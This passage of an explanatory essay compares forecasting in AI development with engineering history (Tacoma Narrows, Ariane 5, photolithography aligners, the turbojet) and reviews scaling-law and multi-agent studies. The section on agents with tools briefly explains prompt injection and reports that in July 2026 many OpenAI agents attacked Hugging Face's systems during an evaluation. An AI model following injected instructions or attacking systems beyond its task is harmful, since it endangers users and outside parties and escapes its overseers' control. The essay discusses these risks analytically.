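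They also found that small batches of problems did better early in training, but larger batches overtook them as computing grew and had a higher ceiling. An engineer who compared the two in a short trial would therefore have chosen the worse one. The curve helps avoid this mistake only if the trial is long enough to reveal its shape, and the researchers had to discard roughly the first 1,500 processor-hours of each run because including them made the fits unstable.

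Two laws that fit the same past results can give different predictions even when the computing less than doubles. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler straight-line law, in which every tenfold increase in computing adds the same number of points. Both fitted the first 200 training steps of a 14-billion-parameter model almost perfectly. The researchers then trained for another 150 steps, to nearly twice the computing. A model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while a model trained on mathematics and programming levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicts. The straight line must fail eventually, because no model can solve more than 100 per cent of the problems, but nobody can tell from the first 200 steps where that will happen. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after the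 film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) examines it in scaling laws.

Predictions also depended on the subject. They were reliable for mathematics, on which the models had trained, and shakier for programming and planning.

A larger model is not always the better choice for a given amount of computing. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) covers a family of models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. With the same computing, the 32-billion model was at first ahead of the 72-billion one, since a smaller model can take more training steps.

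Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, draws much bolder conclusions from less data. His *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares the published benchmark results of OpenAI's reasoning models and estimates that developers need 10,000 times as much computing in reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much when the model is answering. If gains follow the straight-line law, a tenfold increase in training gives half the gain of a tenfold increase in use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees with part of the analysis but objects that the data on reinforcement learning are thin and that training methods have probably become more efficient since those models came out. The objection seems right, since a ratio estimated from one company's early models reflects the methods that company was using.

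### From predicted loss to predicted abilities

Customers want to know whether the model can do their accounts, and nobody can work this out from the formula or from a loss of 1.886.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. It called an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) argued that the jumps came largely from how researchers scored the tests, many of which gave no credit for an answer that was nearly right. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit, many of the jumps became smooth curves.

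Their point follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose an answer consists of ten tokens and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The whole answer is right with probability *p*¹⁰:

| Chance of getting one token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

The model improves steadily in the left column, while a test that counts only complete answers shows almost nothing and then a steep rise.

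This removes much of the mystery, but forecasting is still difficult. A sum with nine correct digits out of ten is useless to someone who needs the right answer, so the steep column is the one that matters in practice. To predict the rise, a researcher must choose the smooth measure in advance, measure it in small models and know how it determines success on the whole task. This is easy for a ten-digit sum, but nobody knows what the equivalent of a token is for a week of legal work.

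*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) narrows the gap in places. It finds that a small model's loss after it has learned from text predicts how well it will do in later reinforcement learning. The relation is a curve, which researchers had to fit to models whose later performance they had already measured. So loss can predict an ability, but only after researchers have measured that ability in a range of models.

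Khatri and colleagues had a less encouraging result. In their small-batch runs, the success rate on held-out problems from the training collection kept rising while scores on other tests stalled. A developer who watched only the predictable measure, the held-out success rate, would have missed the stall.

Whether a model counts as having an ability can depend on how many attempts it gets. Cheng and colleagues started from a 14-billion-parameter model that succeeded in 3.8 per cent of single attempts at BoxNet, a planning task, but solved 34 per cent of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. Training on mathematics raised these figures to 9.9 and 51 per cent. On several mathematics tests, the same sort of training raised the success rate on single attempts but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts.

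One problem is that a score on an open-ended task has no fixed meaning. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) proposes using the Elo scale from chess instead. If an agent makes ten independent attempts, the odds are ten to one that the best one beats a single new attempt, which corresponds to a lead of 400 Elo points. Each further tenfold increase in attempts adds another 400 points, whatever the task. Researchers can therefore tell whether an agent that uses more computing does better or worse than it would by repeating the task and keeping the best attempt, but they still cannot tell from Elo points whether the work is good enough for a customer.

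The dispute is therefore partly settled. Many jumps disappear when researchers measure more finely, and in familiar tasks they can often predict an ability before it appears. But nobody has a general rule for using the loss predicted for a model before training to work out what it will be able to do.

### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

Bridge engineers of the 1930s had a sounder theory of their structures than AI developers have of their systems, and a larger version of a familiar type still surprised them. The first Tacoma Narrows Bridge, in Washington State, was a suspension bridge with a main span of 2,800 feet (853 metres). Clark Eldridge had proposed a deck stiffened by trusses 25 feet deep. The consulting engineer, Leon Moisseiff, replaced these with solid girders only 8 feet deep, according to the state transport department's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*. This made the deck lighter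 and more flexible, and people at the time found it more elegant.

| Bridge | Width to main span | Girder depth to main span |
| --- | --- | --- |
| George Washington | 1:33 | 1:120 |
| Golden Gate | 1:47 | 1:168 |
| Bronx–Whitestone | 1:31 | 1:209 |
| Tacoma Narrows, 1940 | 1:72 | 1:350 |
| Tacoma Narrows, 1950 | 1:46 | 1:112 |

The bridge's proportions were outside the range engineers had tested, although its span was shorter than those of the Golden Gate and the George Washington. The loss formula has a similar weakness. Besiroglu and colleagues found that it failed badly for only five of the recovered models. Those five had by far the fewest training tokens for their size, but they were not the largest models.

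Engineers had treated the wind mainly as a steady sideways push. They neglected the way a moving deck changes the forces that the wind exerts on it. In simplified form, the angle θ by which the deck twists obeys

Iθ″ + (c − aV)θ′ + kθ = 0

where *I* is the deck's inertia, *k* its stiffness, *c* the damping that takes energy out of the motion, and *aV* the energy that a wind of speed *V* feeds in. As long as *aV* is smaller than *c*, any twisting dies away. Above that speed, each swing is larger than the last. Nothing about the wind or the steel changes suddenly at this point. One smoothly growing quantity overtakes another, and a bridge that merely swayed begins to tear itself apart. On heavier, stiffer bridges the same effect existed, but the wind speed at which it would have mattered was out of reach.

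EARTH Magazine's *Washington suffers a pair of debilitating bridge failures* reports that workmen saw the deck move in waves before the bridge was finished. The bridge fell on 7 November 1940, about four months after it opened.

Engineers then did what propeller designers had done and tested models in a wind tunnel. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Tacoma Narrows Bridges* describes the 1950 replacement, which had deeper and wider trusses, slots in the roadway to let air through, and hydraulic dampers. It stood on the old piers, had the same span and, according to WSDOT, was 58 times as rigid. The wind has not damaged it. Once engineers knew they had to account for the deck's motion, scale models became useful again, and they could keep building longer suspension bridges.

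### A failure every thirty years?

Paul Sibly, a doctoral student in London, studied collapses of this kind in the 1970s. His thesis was mainly about failures that happen when engineers extend an existing design to a new situation, according to American Scientist's *Past and Future Failures* (2004). He and his supervisor, Alastair Walker, pointed out that the major cases had come 28 to 33 years apart: the Dee bridge in 1847, the Tay in 1879, Quebec in 1907, Tacoma Narrows in 1940 and the West Gate in Melbourne in 1970. The engineer and writer Henry Petroski made the pattern famous. The proposed explanation, according to Discover's *The man who predicted the bridge collapse kind of*, is that a new generation of engineers takes about thirty years to arrive and forget the old lessons.

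The Geophysical Institute's *Bridge into Troubled Waters* reported at the time that Petroski had used the pattern to forecast a catastrophic failure of a major cable-stayed bridge, a type whose spans were then growing quickly, in or around 2000. No such collapse confirmed the forecast. In 2004 he instead offered footbridges as the latest example of the cycle. When a road bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, he told Discover that the date "might still be in the range". A forecast that a different type of bridge can satisfy seven years late is too loose to test.

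The regularity of the five dates is weaker evidence than it looks. If such failures happened at random, once every 31 years on average, the chance of four gaps in a row between 28 and 33 years would be roughly one in 75,000. But Sibly and Walker chose from a long list of collapses. Bridges often fail for other reasons, and the American database that Engineers Ireland's *Why do bridges fail* discusses has a sharp peak in 1993, when the Mississippi and Missouri flooded. Anyone who decides afterwards which collapses count as major, and which count as extrapolation, has a good deal of freedom to find a regular pattern. Brady (2013), in *The 30 year failure cycle*, asks whether the pattern is a coincidence or something more, and five cases are too few to tell.

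Sibly's account of the circumstances of the collapses deserves more trust than the pattern in their timing. He found that each collapse happened while engineers were building longer or more slender bridges, trusting their calculations more, or cutting the margin of safety, and usually several of these at once. There were typically warning signs, but engineers seldom gave them much attention. An engineer can look for these conditions in a current project, whatever the year. An AI developer can do the same by asking how far the next model lies outside the fitted range, in its proportions as well as its size, and what odd behaviour people have already noticed in the present one.

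## Known parts in a new arrangement

Engineers can depart from a proven design without building anything larger. If they connect familiar components in a new way, most of what they know about each component still applies, but some of what they know about how the components affect one another does not. Many AI products are made this way, when a company connects a language model it already has to tools, a store of notes or other models.

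### Component knowledge and architectural knowledge

Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, distinguished two kinds of knowledge that a company needs to develop a product. Component knowledge concerns each part and the idea behind it. Architectural knowledge concerns how the parts fit together and influence one another. A new product can make either kind obsolete, or both, or neither, which gives four types of innovation:

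| Type | Ideas behind the components | Links between components | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incremental | Kept | Kept | A ceiling fan with better blades |
| Modular | Replaced | Kept | A telephone with digital instead of analogue dialling |
| Architectural | Kept | Changed | A portable fan, for a maker of ceiling fans |
| Radical | Replaced | Changed | Central air conditioning, for the same company |

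A portable fan has a blade, a motor and a control, like a ceiling fan. But its motor and blade sit together in a small housing, so the designers have to work out again how motor size and blade shape limit the airflow. Vincenti's term "radical" can cover the portable fan as a whole product, while Henderson and Clark reserve the word for products that also need new component ideas. They regard all four of their types of innovation as matters of degree.

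Their main claim is that architectural innovation is easy to mistake for routine improvement. Once an industry has settled on a standard layout, companies stop studying alternatives, and what they know about the links between parts turns into habits that determine which engineers meet every week, which information they ignore and which solutions they try first. If the company starts to make portable fans, the motor designers and the blade designers will still meet every week, but they may be discussing the wrong things.

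In the 1970s a car manufacturer used its traditional methods to design a thinner bonnet from a new, stronger steel. In tests the bonnet vibrated with the engine. The methods had worked well with ordinary steel, "although no one knew quite why". Engineers who don't know why a method works cannot tell which change will make it fail. Some rules of thumb for training language models have the same weakness.

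### Five generations of one machine

Henderson and Clark tested their idea on the makers of photolithographic aligners, which chip manufacturers use to copy circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. An aligner holds a mask, a kind of stencil, in position over a wafer with a light-sensitive coating and shines light through the mask. The researchers collected cost and sales data for every development project from 1962, when work on the first commercial aligner began, to 1986. They interviewed more than a hundred people and sent them drafts of the company histories to correct.

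| Generation | What changed | Leading firm and its share of sales | Share of the previous generation's leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contact aligner | The mask touches the wafer | Cobilt, 44% | |
| Proximity aligner | A small gap protects the mask and the wafer | Canon, 67% | Cobilt, no share listed |
| Scanning projection aligner | Mirrors project the mask's image | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
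| First-generation stepper | A lens projects the image onto one part of the wafer after another | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
| Second-generation stepper | Larger lenses, and separate alignment at each site | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

The shares are of cumulative sales up to 1986, when the second-generation steppers were still new, so the last row is the least settled. The core technologies stayed largely the same throughout, and engineers could reuse much of their technical knowledge in the next generation. Yet the leader changed every time, even though the old leader had nearly always invested heavily in the new machine.

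Kasper Instruments supplied about half of the market for contact aligners in 1973. In a contact aligner, a mechanism separates the mask and the wafer while the operator lines them up, and small errors in this mechanism hardly matter because the two touch during the exposure. In a proximity aligner, the mechanism has to hold the mask parallel to the wafer at a precise distance during the exposure. Kasper modified its old mechanism slightly and sold the machine as one that could work either way. When customers complained about accuracy, Kasper mostly blamed their wafer processing, because processing errors had been the main source of trouble with contact aligners. A team at Kasper also examined Canon's proximity aligner and called it "merely a copy". The team used the criteria it had developed for contact aligners, so it did not notice the redesigned mechanism that made Canon's machine better.

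Perkin-Elmer's engineers compared their scanners with the coming steppers and accurately forecast the progress of the individual components. But they missed how improvements in lenses and light-sensitive coatings would interact to give steppers a decisive advantage. Someone who forecasts how good language models, search tools and memory systems will each become could make the same mistake about products that combine them.

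GCA organised its engineers into departments by component. They could improve each component, but few were responsible for understanding how Nikon had integrated the optical system with the rest of the machine.

### Other explanations for the failures

Henderson and Clark admit that other problems contributed to Kasper's decline, including trouble with automatic alignment and high-volume manufacturing and several changes of top management in the late 1970s. They chose the industry partly because it offered several examples of the effect, so their study cannot show how often new arrangements cause established firms to fail. They also assumed, rather than showed, that a company's knowledge comes to mirror the structure of its product and is then hard to change.

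Their classification is also open to dispute. A proximity aligner needed a more accurate mechanism, which is component knowledge, and one could argue that replacing mirrors with a lens changes more than the links. If analysts decide only after a firm has failed that the links were what mattered, it is hard to prove them wrong. In a fairer test, they would classify each innovation before anybody knew which firm would win.

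Clayton Christensen, who studied makers of disk drives in the 1990s, gave a different explanation. He found that established firms had often developed the new kind of drive themselves and put it aside because their main customers did not want it. One of Henderson and Clark's own examples fits his account at least as well as theirs. In the mid-1950s engineers at RCA, which already had all the necessary skills, built a prototype of a portable transistor radio. RCA saw little reason to pursue a radio that seemed inferior, and Sony used a portable transistor radio to enter the American market.

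These objections are stronger against the explanation of why firms failed than against the point about engineering. Whatever ruined Kasper, its engineers misjudged a machine built from familiar parts, using criteria that had worked well for them before.

### Ariane 5

The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, provides better evidence because investigators could reconstruct what happened inside the component that failed. They recovered it from the swamp and savanna near the launch site, read its memory and reproduced the fault in simulation. The component was an inertial reference system, a unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. Its design was practically the same as on Ariane 4, where it had worked. The rocket carried two of these units, one as a backup. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the failure developed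 as follows:

1. The software in both units continued to run an alignment calculation that had no purpose after lift-off.
2. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as rapidly as Ariane 4, so a number related to this velocity grew much larger than engineers had expected.
3. The software tried to convert this number from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The number was too large, and the conversion produced an error.
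4. Both units were built to report any such error and shut down their processors. The backup stopped first, and the active unit stopped a fraction of a second later for the same reason.
5. The rocket's main computer processed the active unit's diagnostic output as if it were flight data, and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.
6. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of flight, began to break up about 39 seconds after the start of the ignition sequence, and destroyed itself as designed.

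On earlier Ariane rockets, engineers let the calculation run on so that the launch team could resume an interrupted countdown without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. The team used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it. The Board presumed that engineers had thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

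They also knew that such conversions could fail, and had identified seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three unprotected, because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent and believed that these three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. On Ariane 4 this was true of the horizontal velocity. Suppose, with invented figures, that the number never exceeded 10,000 on an Ariane 4 flight, which is less than a third of the limit. If the number grows in proportion to velocity, a rocket that is five times as fast at the same moment produces 50,000, which is over the limit.

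The unit had passed rigorous tests, but nobody had tested it with Ariane 5's trajectory. The project partners had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the unit's specification. In simulations of the whole flight, engineers replaced the real units with software models, partly because they considered the units fully qualified. The Board accepted their technical arguments, but it saw a "definite risk" in assuming that separate tests or earlier flights had validated the unit for a new rocket. A ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the fault.

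A component can leave its tested range without anybody changing it, because a new arrangement gives it different inputs. The backup did not help because it ran the same software on the same inputs. It would have protected the rocket against a random hardware fault, the kind of failure the Ariane programme had mainly prepared for.

The trajectory and the size of the number format were both available before the launch, and anyone who compared them would have seen the problem. Experience with Ariane 4 misled the engineers because they did not check the conditions it depended on. That experience would have been much more useful if they had written those conditions down.

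### When old evidence still counts

The Board recommended that the project identify every assumption in the software about the values it would receive, state all restrictions on the use of each unit, and put trajectory data into specifications and tests. It also recommended simulating the complete system before every mission, with as much real equipment as possible.

Other institutions have general rules about how far engineers may rely on a component's history. NASA's guidance on assessing how ready a technology is for use in a project covers "heritage" systems, which have a history of use. When engineers put such a system into a different architecture and a different environment, NASA counts it among the technological advances that the project has to develop, although each part of it may be old. The Aerospace Corporation (2013), which advises the American government on space programmes,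 proposed a rating matrix for deciding whether to reuse old hardware. It warns that engineers should revisit this decision as the design of the new system matures, because they may otherwise discover a necessary modification only when they assemble the system or, worse, when it is in orbit.

When a manufacturer changes a certified aircraft, American rules in principle require the modified aircraft to meet the latest safety requirements, but allow the manufacturer to rely on older ones if the change is not significant. A change is significant if it alters the general configuration or the principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. Ariane 5's reference unit would have counted as a significant change under the last criterion.

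Somebody still has to notice that an assumption has failed. Boeing had the 737 MAX certified as a modification of an aircraft type from the 1960s. Its larger engines sat further forward and changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down. Two of these aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after the software acted on false readings from a single sensor.

Such rules help only where someone has written them for that type of device. Van Gorp and Van de Poel call the laws, standards and accepted procedures for a product its regulative framework. They found that engineers doing normal design could use this framework to settle safety and sustainability questions, but that engineers doing radical design could not rely on it. The Delft car team, for example, had to invent its own norms after it rejected the usual crash tests. The finding is a more specific version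 of a claim they published in 2006, and comes from a project on how engineers handle ethical issues in daily practice, which 4TU.Ethics' *Ethical issues in engineering design* summarises.

A modified aircraft is somewhere between these cases, because an existing rule tells engineers when they must start afresh.

### When AI developers test again

AI developers have written their own rules for when a model needs new tests for dangerous abilities, and the early rules relied heavily on scale. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, required new tests each time the effective computing behind a model grew fourfold. Effective computing counts a better algorithm as additional computing. The policy also required tests every three months, to catch improvements in tools and in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. A year later Anthropic replaced this interval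 with six months' worth of such improvements. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, of December 2023, listed a doubling of effective computing as one trigger for new tests.

OpenAI's revision of April 2025 was closer to the aviation rule. It also covered significant changes in how people could use an existing model, such as permission to fine-tune it or major new features, if these meant that the earlier test report no longer reasonably applied. A developer that follows such a rule has to test again after connecting an old model to something new, even without further training. But the developer decides whether the old report still applies, whereas an aircraft manufacturer has to persuade a regulator.

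Ariane's engineers could have stated their assumption as a single number. An AI developer would find it much harder to list the assumptions behind a test report, because nobody knows which features of the test conditions affect the model's behaviour.

### Agents with tools and memory

When engineers change only the top level of an agent's design hierarchy, by connecting a known model to new things, each connection adds inputs or consequences that were absent when they tested the model alone.

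A model that only answers questions receives text from its user. If engineers connect it to a web browser, it also receives text from strangers' web pages, in the same sequence of tokens. A page can contain a sentence that looks like an instruction, and the model may follow it. Practitioners call this prompt injection. Ariane's main computer had a comparable problem when it processed diagnostic output as flight data, since both came from the same unit.

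A tool also changes how much harm an error can do. A mistaken command in a conversation is only text, but it can delete files if software passes it to an operating system. Memory makes errors last longer, because a false note an agent stores today can become part of its input next month. An engineer who knows the model well can predict many of these problems by tracing what goes into and out of each part, which is a form of control-volume analysis. Estimating how often they will occur is much harder.

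When several agents work together, the output of each becomes input for others, and the number of possible exchanges grows quickly with the number of agents. In July 2026, a large number of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation, which was behavior that nobody had designed.

### Five arrangements of the same agents

Engineers can study arrangements of agents by parameter variation, much as Durand and Lesley studied propellers. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five:

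- a single agent;
- independent agents, whose answers a program joins together without checking them;
- a centralised team, in which one agent distributes the work and checks the results;
- a decentralised team, whose members debate with one another;
- a hybrid, with a coordinator and some direct exchange between the others.

They ran these arrangements with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, 260 configurations in all. Every arrangement had the same tools, prompts and total computing, so each agent in a larger team had less computing.

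| Task | Success rate of one agent | Change with several agents, from worst to best arrangement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Working in a computer terminal | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |
| Routine office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |

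The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so a gain of 81 per cent on the financial tasks is a rise from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent. The average gain from using several agents, across all tasks and arrangements, was about zero.

The logs help explain the differences. To make an object in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and assembled them. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory. The lookup takes one step and every agent could see the inventory, so only the third agent did necessary work. In financial analysis, three agents could study news, company filings and operations in parallel, and the coordinator then combined their findings.

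Kim and colleagues' best-supported finding is that additional agents bring little or nothing once a single agent solves more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. This held for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark in terminal work and software repair. Other results are less secure. They fitted a formula for the total number of turns *T* that *n* agents take:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

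By this formula, ten agents would need about 157 turns, compared with 7 for a single agent. Kim and colleagues infer that teams of more than three or four agents run short of computing power under a fixed budget. But when they tested teams of up to nine agents, one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best with seven. They also report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times, but these figures estimate extra work from the logs. When they count failed tasks instead, the amplification is only about 1.1 to 1.3 times.

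The arrangement made a difference even with the same models. For each of three pairs of a strong and a weak model, a centralised team completed more web tasks when the weak model coordinated and the strong one did the work than when the roles were reversed. The success rates were 21 against 19 per cent, 42 against 37, and 23 against 18. With 100 tasks per configuration, each difference alone could be due to chance, but all three were in the same direction.

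*Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared four systems, from one agent to seven, on terminal tasks with two models, and likewise found that performance peaked at intermediate complexity rather than with the largest team. Extra agents improved accuracy only if the underlying model was good enough. In every system, fewer than half of the solved tasks were solved consistently from one run to the next, so a company could not rely on a team to repeat its successes.

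### Predicting an arrangement's performance

Kim and colleagues also tried to predict results from measurable properties such as a model's score on general benchmarks, the number of tools and the amount of communication between agents. Their equation accounted for 37 per cent of the variation in success rates on configurations held back from the fitting. A much simpler equation, with only the model's capability and the numbers of tools and agents, accounted for 36 per cent. The full equation was much better at choosing among arrangements, picking the best one for 87 per cent of the held-back configurations, compared with 54 per cent for a rule based on capability alone and 20 per cent for random choice.

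They then tested the equation on three newer models, using only the web tasks. All three had a capability score of 75, just above the range of 42 to 71 that Kim and colleagues had used for the fit, so the equation made the same predictions for each:

| Arrangement | Predicted success | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.0 Pro | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 52% | 45% | 36% | 34% |
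| Independent | 41% | 35% | 40% | 36% |
| Centralised | 48% | 48% | 44% | 48% |
| Decentralised | 50% | 48% | 50% | 40% |
| Hybrid | 56% | 39% | 44% | 40% |

The equation favoured the hybrid every time, but the hybrid was never the best. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to extrapolating the effect of capability linearly beyond the fitted range, and partly to underestimating the hybrid's communication overhead when the model is strong. The equation's predictions for centralised teams were good, and broader patterns carried over better than the equation did. Of 15 checks on whether an earlier finding held for a new model, 11 succeeded fully and two in part. The finding that extra agents help less when a single agent already does well held for all three models.

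The study has other limits. Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks each for software repair and terminal work, so the result for a single configuration is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. They did not adapt the prompts to each model. Their equation also predicted success rates poorly on a benchmark they had left out of the fit.

A more basic difficulty is that the equation requires measurements of the arrangement itself, such as how many extra turns it takes and how much its agents duplicate one another's work. Kim and colleagues obtained these from the logs of systems they had already run. An engineer who thinks of a sixth arrangement would have to build and run it before applying the equation to it.

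## A new principle of operation

The turbojet did away with the principle behind earlier aircraft engines, in which pistons turned a propeller. It is a useful case because experts on piston engines left written judgements about whether a new kind of engine was possible, and most of those judgements were wrong.

In a turbojet, a compressor squeezes the incoming air, fuel burns in it continuously, and the hot gas drives a turbine that turns the compressor. The energy left in the gas goes into the jet that pushes the aircraft forward. Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer and pilot, patented such an engine in 1930. Hans von Ohain, a young German physicist, arrived at a similar layout without knowing of Whittle's patent. Edward Constant's history of the turbojet includes two other Germans, the aircraft designer Herbert Wagner and the engineer Helmut Schelp, who worked for the air ministry.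 None of the four had made a career of designing piston engines.

### Giving up an engine that was still improving

Constant wanted to know why anyone would abandon an engine that got better every year. His answer was the "presumptive anomaly." Even if nothing has failed yet, engineers face one when assumptions drawn from science indicate either that the conventional technology will fail or work badly under some future conditions, or that a radically different technology would do the job much better.

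Kuhn's anomalies are observations that contradict what scientists expect. Priestley, for example, began to puzzle over oxygen after it behaved strangely in the test. A presumptive anomaly is a conclusion about flights that nobody has flown, so it is only as reliable as the theory behind it.

According to Constant, aerodynamic theory in the 1920s suggested that streamlined aircraft could fly much faster than existing ones, and that propellers would work badly at those speeds. The tip of a propeller spins and moves forward at the same time. If the aircraft flies at speed *V* and the propeller has diameter *D* and turns *n* times a second, the speed of the tip through the air is

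v = √(V² + (πnD)²)

Near the speed of sound, drag on the tip rises sharply. A jet has the opposite problem. Its thrust is m(v_j − V), where *m* is the mass of air per second and v_j the speed at which the air leaves the engine. Multiplying by *V* gives the useful power. The engine also has to supply the energy added to the air, which is ½m(v_j² − V²) per second. Dividing one by the other gives the share of that energy that moves the aircraft:

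η = 2V / (V + v_j)

The table shows the results of both formulas for a three-metre propeller that turns 25 times a second and for a jet that leaves at 600 metres per second. The results are for an altitude of about 10,000 metres, where sound travels at roughly 300 metres per second.

| Flight speed | Propeller tip speed, relative to sound | Share of the jet's energy that moves the aircraft |
| --- | --- | --- |
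| 250 mph | 87% | 31% |
| 400 mph | 99% | 46% |
| 500 mph | 108% | 54% |
| 600 mph | 119% | 62% |

An engineer could do these sums before any aircraft had flown at 500 miles per hour. The sums leave out losses inside the engine, and a designer can delay the trouble at the propeller tips by turning the propeller more slowly. But the sums still show a working technology approaching its limit while an inefficient one improves.

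Historians disagree about whether the inventors reasoned this way. NASA's *Engines and Innovation* (1991), a history by Virginia Dawson, rejects Constant's explanation and finds little evidence that propeller tips influenced Whittle or von Ohain. In her account, the turbojet attracted them because it was simple and suited to flight. Piston engines had become complicated, with many cylinders, superchargers (compressors that supply denser air at altitude) and intercoolers to deal with the extra heat. Whittle thought that cold air at altitude would make a turbine engine more efficient, that the aircraft's speed would help compress the air, and that the turbine would use only part of the gas's energy.

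Some evidence supports Constant. Arthur (2007), in *The structure of invention*, reports that Whittle wanted to do without the propeller if possible. He also quotes von Ohain's remark that a jet could slow the incoming air before it reached any part sensitive to the speed of sound. Inventors' later explanations are weak evidence of what motivated them in their early twenties, so the question may stay open. Constant's concept applies either way, because if Dawson is right, the inventors were still acting on the second half of its definition, the expectation that a different engine would do better.

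### What the experts expected

In *Jet Propulsion for Airplanes* (1923), the physicist Edgar Buckingham compared a jet with an ordinary engine and propeller for the American air service. He concluded that at 250 miles per hour, the highest speed then expected, a jet would burn about four times as much fuel (five times, according to NASA's history). He saw "no prospect whatsoever" that jet propulsion would be of practical value. According to *Exploring Unknown Technology*, a history of the American government's Langley laboratory, his analysis was sound but relied on faulty assumptions, including that aircraft turbines would have to be as heavy as those in blast furnaces.

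The table suggests that he had a good case at 250 miles per hour, but engineers kept using his conclusion after the conditions had changed. Researchers at Langley, part of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), NASA's predecessor, accepted it throughout the 1920s and early 1930s. Eastman Jacobs, an aerodynamicist there, did not order a new calculation for 500 miles per hour until January 1939.

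Other experts relied on the poor record of existing turbines. Small improvements in efficiency make a large difference because a gas turbine engine has to drive its own compressor. In an invented example, an ideal turbine would produce 200 units of power and an ideal compressor would need 100. If both are 65 per cent efficient, the turbine produces 130 units and the compressor needs 154, so the engine cannot keep itself running. At 80 per cent, the turbine produces 160 and the compressor needs 125, which leaves 35 units for propulsion. Whittle complained that people took the low efficiencies of the day for granted, and he was convinced that engineers could improve them a great deal.

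In June 1940 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences reported that the gas turbine "could hardly be considered a feasible application to airplanes", mainly because of weight. The MIT Gas Turbine Laboratory's *Early Gas Turbine History* reproduces the passage. The committee included Theodore von Kármán, one of the world's leading aerodynamicists.

Ten months earlier, on 27 August 1939, a small Heinkel aircraft had flown in Germany with von Ohain's engine, which produced about 1,100 pounds of thrust. In May 1941 the Gloster E.28/39 flew in Britain with Whittle's engine. The committee can't be blamed for not knowing about these projects, since both were secret, but von Ohain had already built the kind of engine whose feasibility it was judging.

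The committee's task partly explains the mistake. The National Academy of Sciences' *Investigation of possibilities of gas turbine for marine propulsion* (1940) was a study of ship engines, and it did recommend that the navy start a gas turbine programme. A ship's engine must run for years, and a few extra tons do little harm. The industrial turbines of the time had similar requirements. The first one to generate electricity for a town started running at Neuchâtel, Switzerland, in 1939 and ran for 63 years. The jet engines that Germany put into service in 1944 lasted a few dozen hours at best. Engineers can make an engine much lighter if they accept such a short life.

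Horsepower is also an awkward measure for a jet because it depends on the aircraft's speed. Thrust horsepower is the engine's thrust in pounds times the aircraft's speed in miles per hour, divided by 375. A jet with 1,100 pounds of thrust delivers no horsepower when the aircraft stands still, 733 at 250 miles per hour and 1,467 at 500. Anyone who compares engines by weight per horsepower must first decide how fast the aircraft will fly.

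Roy Fedden, who designed piston engines at Bristol, wrote in 1933 that he did not anticipate "any radical changes" in the type of engine then in use. His article covered the next decade, and in 1943 nearly every military aircraft still had piston engines. He was mostly right about which engines would be in service but wrong about what was possible. He also expected any radically new engine to appear in cars first.

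General Henry Arnold, the head of the American air forces, was cautious even after he had seen Whittle's engine. In 1941 he recalled people in England telling him that pursuit aircraft would have no more piston engines within ten years. He wrote that in thirty years of aviation he had seen too many inventions that were going to revolutionise everything, so he was enthusiastic but "not super-enthusiastic". This is a reasonable attitude for someone who has no way to tell a good radical proposal from a bad one, but Arnold had one by then, because he could watch the engine run. He arranged for General Electric to copy it. The company's specialists had both the plans and an engine, but they doubted that it would work until the British engineers switched it on.

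### Knowledge that misled and knowledge that helped

Of Vincenti's categories of knowledge, quantitative data misled the sceptics most. They had real figures for the weight and efficiency of turbines, but those figures described machines designed to stand on the ground for decades. Their criteria also misled them, because low fuel consumption at 250 miles per hour was a sensible aim for an airline in 1930 but the wrong one for a fighter aircraft ten years later. Their fundamental design concepts limited the search, since engineers who took pistons for granted looked for ways to improve piston engines, such as better cooling fins.

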